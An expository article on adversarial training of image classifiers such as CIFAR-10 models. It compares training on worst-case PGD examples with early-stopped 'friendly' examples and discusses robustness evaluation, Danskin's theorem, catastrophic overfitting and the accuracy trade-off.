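# Worst-case or least adversarial examples: how the choice of attack in adversarial training shapes the decision boundary

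## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning classifier to resist small, malicious changes to its inputs. During training, an attack algorithm slightly alters each example to make the model misclassify it, and the model then learns from the altered example paired with the correct label. Most of the research uses image classifiers. The method has outlasted many rival defences that stronger attacks later broke, but a model trained this way makes more mistakes on unaltered images. Researchers disagree about how much of this loss of accuracy is avoidable, and much of the disagreement is about how damaging the altered examples should be.

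### Classifiers, losses and decision boundaries

An image classifier gives an image a score for each class in a fixed set and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers in this debate usually test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and aeroplanes. Each photograph is 32 pixels on a side, and every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with one label, and the decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet and the two highest scores tie.

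Training adjusts the numbers inside the classifier, called weights and written θ. A loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the model with weights θ does on image x when the correct label is y. Most of this work uses the cross-entropy loss, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1. Ordinary training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss over the training images.

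### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that lies very near a correctly classified one and yet receives a different label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal version. Suppose a classifier with scores $g_k$ correctly assigns image x to class c. Then z is an adversarial example for x if

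$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z)\leq \varepsilon, \qquad z \in \mathcal{D},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of valid images, d is some measure of distance, and ε is the budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The most common distance is the largest change to any single colour value (the ℓ∞ distance), and the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255.

In visible terms, a colour value of 128, halfway up the scale, may end up anywhere between 120 and 136. That is about 3% of the full range in either direction, and a person looking at the two pictures would usually see no difference worth mentioning. But the attacker may shift all 3,072 values at once, each in whichever direction does the most harm. The allowed points therefore fill a small cube around the image. (Papers call it the ε-ball, which is correct for this distance and unhelpful to the imagination.)

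Tiny shifts do so much damage because their effects add up. For example, a toy classifier might multiply each of the 3,072 values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and decide by the sign of the total. Random noise that moves every value up or down by 8/255 mostly cancels out, and typically moves the total by less than 0.02. An attacker who matches each shift to the sign of its weight moves the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, which is more than fifty times as much for the same shift per value. Deep networks are not linear, but an attacker can exploit them in much the same way by following the gradient.

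### The min-max objective

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are, they proposed to minimise the average loss after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

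Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of labelled images, and δ is the change to an image. The expression contains two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible while the weights are held fixed; the resulting image, x + δ, is the worst-case example. The outer problem is to find weights that keep even this largest loss small. If the loss is low at its true maximum, it is low everywhere in the cube, so no attack within the budget can raise the loss above that maximum. "Standard adversarial training" means training on these worst-case examples.

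Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which climbs the loss in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

First comes the gradient, $\nabla_x L$. For each of the 3,072 values it indicates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. PGD keeps only the sign, plus or minus, and discards the magnitude. It then moves every value by the same fixed amount α, the step size, in the direction that raises the loss. Finally the projection Π pulls back any value that has strayed outside the budget. (The name says "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

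*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses typical settings: a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. If a colour value starts at 128 and its gradient stays positive, the first four steps take it to 130, 132, 134 and 136. The fifth would take it to 138, outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 136. If the gradient's sign later flips because the other values have moved, the value starts back down. Ten steps of 2 cover a distance of 20, more than the budget's full width of 16, which leaves the search some room to change direction. PGD-K denotes a run of K steps, and training often begins each run from a random point inside the budget. In practice, the "worst-case example" is the last point of a full PGD-K run.

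Training then alternates between attacking images and updating the weights. The trainer takes a batch of images (128 in Wang and colleagues' experiments), freezes the weights, and runs PGD on every image. It then holds the attacked images fixed, computes the loss on them using their original, correct labels, and updates the weights to reduce that loss. PGD has to attack each image afresh in every later pass through the data, because the weights have changed and the boundary has moved. With ten steps per attack, each update takes roughly eleven forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

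### Margin and the two kinds of accuracy

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point that the model classifies differently. If the model labels an image correctly and the margin exceeds ε, no attack within the budget can succeed. If the margin is smaller, an adversarial example exists, whether or not a given attack finds it. An illustration in Mądry and colleagues' paper shows how requiring a margin larger than ε can change the boundary. A straight line separates two groups of points, but it crosses the squares around some of them, which mark the perturbations within the budget. A boundary that crosses none of the squares has to bend.

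Two numbers summarise how a model does. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, make the relation between them exact by splitting the robust error into two parts:

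$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

A model can lose robust accuracy in two ways. The natural error counts images that it misclassifies with no attack. The boundary error counts images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

### Why the test attack matters

Robust accuracy is defined under a named attack because a failed attack does not prove that an image is safe; the search may have been poor. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is.

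The simplest attack in common use is FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full size ε. PGD-20 takes twenty smaller steps. C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, uses a different objective. In the version that Mądry and colleagues used, PGD maximises the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score, instead of the cross-entropy loss. The results below are for two networks after standard adversarial training. One is a wide residual network from Mądry and colleagues' paper, and the other is a ResNet-18, a common and much smaller 18-layer design, from Wang and colleagues' reproduction.

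| Test attack on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Wide ResNet (2017) | ResNet-18 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% | 82.92% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | – |
| PGD, shorter run | 50.0% (7 steps) | 51.81% (10 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 45.8% (20 steps) | 50.34% (100 steps) |
| C&W | 46.8% | 48.51% |
| AutoAttack | – | 46.74% |

On the ResNet-18, using ten times as many PGD steps lowers the score by only 1.5 points, while changing the loss function lowers it by another 1.8. As Croce and Hein argue, the number of steps alone is a poor guide to an attack's strength, because PGD with a fixed step size soon stops making progress. C&W is stronger than PGD-20 on one network but slightly weaker on the other, so no single attack is a safe choice.

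PGD can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant doesn't change its predictions, but it pushes the probability of the predicted class to almost 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. This problem is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein found a published model that still classified 79.67% of test images correctly under an improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under their full set of attacks. Dividing the model's scores by a constant before running PGD exposed much of the weakness.

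Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings, so that users don't have to tune it and can't weaken it by tuning it badly. Two of the four are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls, each using a different loss. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. A Mądry model fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, while one rival defence fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, which put it behind the older method it had seemed to beat. AutoAttack has since become the standard test. *RobustBench*,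 a public leaderboard, used it to score more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Its scores are still upper limits on robust accuracy, because other attacks could succeed where these four fail, but they are much tighter limits than earlier evaluations gave.

### The price of robustness

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by roughly 8 to 10 points on two wide networks that were each trained both ways. Holding the network fixed like this gives the fairest comparison. Mądry and colleagues' wide ResNet reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 reached 95.29% and 85.49%, respectively.

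The same group's method, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The penalty measures the difference between the model's outputs on that image and on an attacked copy, which PGD chooses to make the difference large. The penalty's weight (1/λ in their notation) controls how much clean accuracy the trainer gives up for robustness.

With a penalty weight of 0.1, ResNet-18 reached 91.31% clean accuracy and 26.53% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. At a weight of 1 it reached 87.01% and 44.68%, and at 5 it reached 81.72% and 50.64%. Each increase in the weight raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, and beyond a weight of 1, each further point of robust accuracy came with a larger loss of clean accuracy than the last. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 added 11 points of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by less than 2 points, whereas raising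 it from 4 to 5 added only 0.4 of a point of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by more than a point.

Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced both baselines on ResNet-18 and evaluated them with AutoAttack, the stricter test. Averaged over three runs, standard adversarial training reached 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, while TRADES reached 79.67% and 47.62%. The clean accuracy of standard adversarial training is more than 8 points below the 91.31% that the same architecture reached with TRADES at its lightest setting, though the two papers' training recipes differ somewhat. Out of 100 test images, the model from standard adversarial training misclassifies about 17 without an attack and another 36 under AutoAttack, so its boundary error is about twice its natural error.

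Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which accuracy and robustness must trade off. Let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1, cut into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate. A classifier that has learned the stripes perfectly makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can raise its error, so it is the more robust of the two. Photographs may not resemble the stripes. Wang and colleagues cite work by Yao-Yuan Yang and others, who found in 2020 that the classes in several common image sets lie more than 2ε apart, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on them. The loss of accuracy also varies a great deal with the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, raising the TRADES penalty from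 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%.

If the data do not force all of the accuracy loss, some of it may come from the training procedure, and the choice of adversarial example is an obvious possible cause. The min-max objective calls for the worst-case example within the perturbation budget. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argued that such examples can end up deep among the images of another class, where fitting them damages the decision boundary. They proposed stopping PGD at or soon after the model's first mistake. Both approaches use the same budget and give the attacked image its correct label, but they train on different points within that budget.

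## The case for training on the worst-case example

The main argument for training on the worst-case example is that if the loss is low there, it is low at every other point within the budget. With cross-entropy, a loss below about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) means that the model gives the correct class a probability above one half, so no other class can score higher. If the highest loss in the cube around an image is below 0.69, the model classifies every point in the cube correctly, and no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Mądry and colleagues wanted a guarantee of this kind because it was unclear which attacks earlier defences would stop.

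A low loss at a milder point doesn't guarantee a low loss elsewhere in the cube. Suppose training reduces the loss to 0.2 halfway between the image and a corner of the cube. The loss at the corner could still be 0.3 or 5, and finding out would require searching there.

The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, and PGD may stop at a lower peak. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, even though the peaks were far apart. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find a much higher loss. Later evidence is broadly consistent with this, since AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of a Mądry model by only 3 points. The bigger difficulty is getting the loss low enough. The wide network from 2017 still misclassified more than half of the test images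 under PGD-20, so the guarantee does not cover those images.

### Danskin's theorem

Training also needs a direction in which to move the weights. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image:

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The trainer wants to lower φ but computes the gradient of something simpler, the loss at one attacked image held fixed. This looks suspect, because the worst point moves when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, justifies the shortcut under certain conditions. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

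$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

The gradient at the worst-case example is then the gradient of the worst-case loss φ, so a small enough step against it lowers φ unless the gradient is zero.

Training on a milder adversarial example, by contrast, can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose a two-class model has a single weight θ, currently 0, and an image has only two allowed perturbations, A and B. The loss is 1 + θ at A and 0.8 − θ at B. Both perturbations fool the model, and A is the worst case. Training on A lowers θ, and a change of 0.05 reduces the worst-case loss from 1 to 0.95. Training on B raises θ, and a change of the same size reduces the loss at B to 0.75 but increases the loss at A to 1.05. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a wrongly chosen point can also have a gradient of zero, which stalls training.

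The theorem holds only if the loss varies smoothly with the weights and the attack finds a true maximum. The formula above also requires that maximum to be unique. Real training doesn't strictly meet any of these conditions.

The lack of smoothness is probably harmless. The loss has kinks because networks contain ReLUs, units that pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks occupy a vanishing share of the space, and that training will practically never land on one.

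Inexact attacks are a more serious problem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, because PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly, but notes that the training works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem still holds for an attacker confined to a smaller region in which the point PGD found has the highest loss. This is true, but the same argument would justify training on mild examples just as well, because any attacked image has the highest loss in some region, even if that region contains only the image itself.

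Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the gradient at any maximiser, unique or not, gives a descent direction. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the maximiser is not unique. Let the loss be θδ, with δ anywhere between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then |θ|, which has its minimum at θ = 0, where every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, and a step against it raises the worst-case loss, however small the step. The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction. That inference holds on a smooth slope but fails at the bottom of a V, such as |θ| at θ = 0.

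The toy model has the same problem after θ changes by 0.1. A and B then both have a loss of 0.9, and lowering either loss raises the other. Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near-ties seem to be common. Cevher's lecture on this work, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, shows that PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similarly high losses. The same pattern had made PGD look reliable as a search method.

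Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, which attacks each image several times and combines the resulting gradients into one step. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (layers that rescale the network's internal values), which include most networks in use, and they write that current theory cannot explain why. So the theorem gives a reason to expect better directions from high-loss points, but doesn't prove it for any network in common use. More direct support comes from the 2017 experiments, in which the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training.

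### What happens when the training attack is too weak

Supporters of worst-case training can also point to a long record of failures when networks are trained on attacks that need little compute. FGSM, the single-step attack, makes adversarial training several times faster. When Mądry and colleagues trained their wide network on FGSM examples at 8/255, it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked test images, compared with 90.3% of unmodified images. Under seven-step PGD, its accuracy was 0.0%. FGSM produces such a narrow set of changes that the network had learned to recognise them.

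Researchers now call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, describe it as an abrupt collapse during training, in which robustness falls to nearly zero while clean accuracy stays high. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trained a wide residual network with FGSM at several budgets, with three runs for each:

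| Budget in training and testing | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81% | 74.72% |
| 4/255 | 87.86% | 61.58% |
| 8/255 | 84.89% | 0.00% |
| 12/255 | 80.23% | 0.00% |
| 16/255 | 74.61% | 0.00% |

Somewhere between 4/255 and 8/255 the method stops working altogether, and clean accuracy gives no warning of it.

The dependence on the budget fits the way FGSM works. It extrapolates in a straight line from the slope of the loss at the original image across the full budget. Over a short distance the loss is nearly straight, so FGSM lands close to where PGD would. Over a longer distance the network can bend the loss surface until the slope at the image leads to a harmless corner of the cube, while the high losses lie elsewhere in it. From then on the training examples are harmless, and the training loss doesn't reveal the problem.

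Mehouachi and Jabari connect the collapse with gradients that are concentrated in a few pixel values. FGSM moves all 3,072 values by the same amount, including those where the gradient is almost zero. If the gradient is equally strong everywhere, the FGSM step points the same way as the gradient. If almost all of the gradient is in 30 values, the angle between them is about 84 degrees. They saw this angle rise sharply as the collapse began, and they prevented the collapse by adapting the shape of the step to the gradient. But they call the underlying mechanism elusive, and other researchers describe the same collapse as a distortion of the decision boundary.

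Training does not always need many steps. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty fast methods on the same architectures. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training without repairs reached 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, even at its best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images. Several single-step methods with repairs reached about 50%, against 50.49% for multi-step PGD training with weight averaging (which keeps a running average of the weights). One of them, LIET, scored 49.99% in 37% of the training time. A training attack has to keep finding high-loss points as the model changes, and a carefully designed single step can apparently do that.

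The collapse of FGSM training is good evidence against attacks that search badly, but little evidence against training on least adversarial examples, which weakens the attack in a different way. FGSM is weak because it misses adversarial examples that exist. Friendly adversarial training stops PGD early only after it has found a mistake, and otherwise runs it to the end. A model that learns to resist the mild examples therefore faces stronger ones in the next round, whereas a model that has learned to make FGSM fail faces no effective attack. Against deliberate early stopping, advocates of worst-case training have to rely on the guarantee and the argument from Danskin's theorem.

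### Network capacity

Worst-case training can also fail because the network is too small. Mądry and colleagues trained a series of small networks on MNIST, doubling the size each time. The smallest networks could learn the digits through ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every image. The loss on PGD examples fell as capacity increased.

On CIFAR-10, Madry et al. compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide. PGD training reduced the narrow network's clean accuracy by 13.3 points, from 92.7% to 79.4%, but the wide network's by only 7.9 points. The wide network was also slightly more robust, with 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20 against 43.7% for the narrow one. They argued that a small network cannot bend its decision boundary enough to avoid the whole cube of allowed perturbations around every image. They therefore recommended training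 a large network against the strongest attack available.

On this view, much of the lost accuracy comes from insufficient capacity, and weakening the attack reduces the loss without addressing its cause. This argument is less helpful to anyone who has to work with a fixed network. If that network cannot fit the worst-case examples, the min-max objective sacrifices accuracy on ordinary images, and the MNIST results show how large the sacrifice can be. The CIFAR-10 results also cover only two widths, which is weak evidence for how the loss of accuracy changes with network size.

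### Maximising the loss does not maximise the error

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) still want a worst-case attacker, but in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* they object to what the attacker maximises in standard adversarial training. The classification error is what matters, and it is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. Because the error jumps between these values, it provides no gradient, so researchers substitute a smooth surrogate such as cross-entropy. This is sound for the defender because the surrogate is an upper bound on the error (up to a constant factor), so lowering it lowers the most the error can be. But the attacker raises the surrogate, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the error rises too.

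Their example uses a limit with very many classes, but ten are enough. Suppose that at one point in the cube the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The model is narrowly right, but its cross-entropy loss is 2.21. At another point the correct class gets 0.49 and a single rival gets 0.51, so the model is wrong with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker maximising cross-entropy picks the first point and misses the adversarial example at the second.

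This cannot happen with two classes, and with ten it can happen only for losses between 0.69 and 2.30. Below 0.69 the model is always right, so the guarantee from the start of the section still holds. Above 2.30 the model is always wrong, because the highest of ten class probabilities must be at least 0.10.

The alternative that Robey and colleagues propose is to maximise, as the C&W attack does, the lead of a wrong class over the correct one. For an image with correct label y and a wrong class j, the attacker solves

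$$\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\neq y}\;\bigl[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\bigr],$$

where $f_\theta(\cdot)_j$ is the score of class j. If the maximum is positive, the model makes a mistake at that point. If it is negative, no adversarial example exists within the budget. The scores are differentiable almost everywhere, so the attacker can follow gradients without a surrogate. The resulting algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate attack towards each wrong class, nine of them on CIFAR-10, and keeps the one with the largest lead. The defender then minimises ordinary cross-entropy at that point. Because one player's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss, the game is not zero-sum.

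In their experiments on a ResNet-18, the main benefit was stability late in training. In standard adversarial training, robust test accuracy peaks early and then gradually declines. This decline, called robust overfitting, is milder than the collapse seen with FGSM. The table gives accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack.

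| Training attack | Clean (best) | PGD-40 (best → last) | APGD (best → last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% → 39.45% | 44.36% → 42.62% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% → 45.00% | 44.32% → 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% → 48.70% | 45.27% → 45.25% |

At ten steps and the best checkpoint, BETA training is about as robust as PGD training and 1.7 points more accurate on clean images. Its robustness then stays level, while that of PGD training declines. The size of that decline is unclear because it is 6.5 points under PGD-40 but only 1.7 under APGD, which should be the stronger test. BETA's stability also requires nine attacks per image, compared with one for PGD.

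When used to test models, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading models. But a targeted version of APGD, already part of AutoAttack, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine, so the margin objective added little to existing tests. These results don't affect the theoretical criticism, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates in full.

The reformulation complicates the worst-case position because classification error treats all mistakes equally. A point that barely fools the model has an error of 1, and so does the point with the highest loss in the cube, so both solve the attacker's original problem. BETA increases the lead in order to find a mistake, but once the lead is positive, the error cannot rise any further. An attack that always found a mistake when one existed could stop at the first one, and finding none would still certify the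 model as robust. The reasons for going further are that real searches miss mistakes, and that a training step that lowers the loss at a mild example can raise it elsewhere in the cube.

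## The argument that worst-case examples distort the boundary

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed friendly adversarial training in 2020, accept that the worst-case example has the highest loss but doubt that a partly trained model can learn well from it. PGD takes a fixed number of steps and does not stop when the model first misclassifies the image. Against a weak model, most of the steps may come after the attack has succeeded, and the final image may be far past the decision boundary.

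### The crossover argument

The argument has four premises:

1. PGD keeps climbing the loss after it has fooled the model.
2. The later points of the run land among the data of another class. An attacked cat, say, ends up where the dogs are. This is the crossover.
3. The model has to fit the displaced cats and the dogs around them at the same time, under different labels.
4. The boundary therefore bends around the displaced points, which costs accuracy on ordinary images. If the network cannot bend it far enough, training fails.

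Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of two groups of points in a plane. Between the sixth and tenth steps of PGD, the attacked points from each group are well inside the other group.

The first premise clearly holds for a model that has had only ordinary training. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD runs against small networks that classify greyscale pictures of clothing. The ordinarily trained network typically failed at the first step, which left nineteen more to raise the loss. But a network trained against attacks of the same size classified 73% of the test images correctly under PGD-20. On images it had classified correctly before the attack, its mean final loss was below 0.45. PGD can't overshoot a boundary it never crosses, so on this evidence the problem shrinks as adversarial training succeeds. Clothing pictures are an easy case,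 though, and adversarially trained networks still misclassify about half of the CIFAR-10 test images under PGD.

The third premise needs a qualification. Standard adversarial training attacks every image in the batch, so the model never sees the unmodified dogs. They matter only indirectly, because each lies inside its own cube of allowed perturbations. If the attacked cats and dogs swapped places without mixing, the attacked batch would be no harder to fit than the original, since the model could swap its labels. The next round of attacks would then push everything back. The batch becomes harder to fit when the classes mix, so that points with different labels lie close together.

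### Why the size of the loss cannot carry the argument

The loss affects training only through its gradient, so the large losses of worst-case examples don't by themselves explain the harm these examples do. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct class. The size of this derivative, 1 − p, measures how strongly an example pushes that score up.

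Suppose early stopping leaves a cat at a point where the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.45. The loss is 0.80 and the pull is 0.55. A full PGD run takes the same cat to a point where the probability is 0.01. The loss there is 4.61, nearly six times as large, but the pull is 0.99, which is less than double. However far the attack goes, the pull cannot exceed 1. (The change in each weight also depends on how strongly that weight affects the score at that point, but this too depends on where the point is.)

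So the argument must depend on where the example lies. If the second cat lies among dogs that the model labels correctly with a probability of 0.99, each dog pulls on its own score with a strength of 0.01, so it takes 99 dogs to match the cat. The boundary will tend to move towards the dogs until their probabilities fall far enough for their combined pull to balance the cat's. If a cat and a dog land on the same point, no boundary can separate them, and the best compromise gives each label a probability of one half, with a loss of 0.69 for both. The early-stopped cat pulls more than half as hard as the second cat, but mostly on the part of the boundary right beside it, where there may be few dogs.

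This argument assumes that attacked images of cats end up near images of dogs. Whether they can do so in pixel space depends on how far apart the classes lie in the data. The evidence from Zhang and colleagues comes from inside the network rather than from pixel space.

### Crossover inside the network

Each layer of a network turns its input into a new list of numbers, and the last layers use these lists to separate the classes. Two photographs with very different pixels may therefore have similar lists several layers in. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge in the slides for their 2020 conference talk, *Friendly Adversarial Training*, that crossover on CIFAR-10 may not appear in the input space and may occur only in the middle layers.

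Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in the seventh layer of an eight-layer network, using two CIFAR-10 classes, birds and deer. They first trained the network on unmodified images. Then they attacked the images in two ways, with a full PGD-20 run and with a version that stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Both attacks used a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a step size of 0.007. The researchers plotted the layer's outputs in two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points vary most.

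The unmodified birds and deer formed separate groups. PGD-20 mixed the groups heavily, while the early-stopped examples mixed much less. The sixth and eighth layers gave similar results, as did a wide residual network with all ten classes. The plots for that network show deer, horses and trucks. The results were also similar with t-SNE, a non-linear plotting method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.

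These plots are weaker evidence than they look. A network trained only on clean images has almost no defence, so PGD-20 will fool it on nearly every image. The eighth layer's outputs are the class scores, so a bird that the model labels as a deer must have deer-like scores there. Early-stopped examples lie near the boundary because the algorithm stops there. Much of the contrast between the plots therefore follows from how the two attacks work.

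Flattening to two dimensions can also place distant points at the same location and distort the distances between others, as Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. If two groups are apart in a PCA plot, they are apart in the full space, but groups that overlap in the plot may still be separate along a direction that it leaves out. In a t-SNE plot, even groups that look separate may not be separate in the full space.

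The plots support the modest claim that a full attack shifts this network's internal representations much further than an early-stopped one. But they show only the starting point of adversarial training, so they can't establish whether the mixing persists once the network has trained against the attack, or whether it harms the boundary. The comparison also confounds stopping at the boundary with making a smaller change. At 0.007 per step, PGD can reach the edge of the budget in five steps, while an image that fools the network after one step has moved by less than a quarter of the budget. A full PGD run with a much smaller budget might produce just as little mixing.

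### Larger training budgets

Zhang and colleagues' better evidence comes from fully trained networks. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0.03 to 0.15 (roughly 8/255 to 38/255), and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.06. The attack took at most ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. They compared standard adversarial training with three versions of early stopping, which halted the attack at the model's first mistake (τ = 0) or one or three steps later (τ = 1 and τ = 3). The main tests used a fixed budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN.

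Large training budgets are desirable in practice because robustness often fails to extend to larger attacks. Durgule's network trained with a budget of 0.1 fell from 73% to 8% accuracy when the attacker's budget doubled.

As the training budget grew, the robust accuracy of standard training rose slightly, then fell sharply once the budget exceeded about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on SVHN. Early-stopped training had higher clean accuracy, and the gap widened with the budget. It also remained robust under PGD at budgets where standard training no longer was. The version with τ = 3 stayed robust at larger budgets than standard training did, but its robust accuracy began to decline above 0.09 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues suspect that crossover affects this version too above that budget.

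The step sizes make this plausible. With a budget of 0.09, each step is 0.009, so three extra steps can move a colour value by another 0.027 after the model's first mistake, which is almost the whole of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Stopping at the first mistake limits the overshoot to part of a single step. Standard training goes furthest past the boundary and fails first, and the version with three extra steps fails next, which is the order that follows from the crossover argument.

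Limited network capacity would produce the same order, because a weaker attack makes the task easier for a fixed network whether or not the classes mix. Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks also failed under PGD training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to crossover but did not measure crossover in the models that collapsed. The collapse also begins at nearly twice the usual budget of 8/255. Standard training works at 8/255, so evidence for the milder claim that crossover reduces accuracy there has to come from the smaller gap in clean accuracy at that budget.

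On CIFAR-10, both kinds of training did badly under the C&W attack when the training budget exceeded about 0.075, even though scores under PGD kept rising in part of that range. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two attacks follow different gradients, so a model trained on many PGD examples may come to resist PGD in particular. This is plausible, and if it is right, some of the apparent success of early stopping at large budgets is specific to PGD. The sweep includes no AutoAttack scores that would show how much.

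### Earlier objections to strong attacks early in training

Before the crossover argument, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) argued in *Curriculum Adversarial Training* that a model trained on PGD's worst examples from the first update overfits to that attack. They proposed a curriculum in which the model learns first from unmodified images, then from PGD-1 examples, then PGD-2, and so on up to PGD-7 on CIFAR-10. The model moves to the next stage when its accuracy on held-out images has not improved for ten epochs (passes through the training data).

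Cai and colleagues reported that a DenseNet-161, a large image classifier, trained with their method kept 69.27% accuracy under the worst of many attacks, against 46.18% in their own run of standard training. The curriculum alone reached only 41.40%. Mixing examples from earlier lessons into every batch, to stop the model forgetting them, reduced this to 1.20%, because the model then had no resistance to attacks longer than those in its lessons. The gains appeared only when they also rounded every colour value to 4 bits, or 16 levels, before the network received it. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, which can mask gradients, and they acknowledge that earlier researchers had easily broken it as a defence on its own. The 69.27% result is therefore weak evidence on whether strong early attacks do harm.

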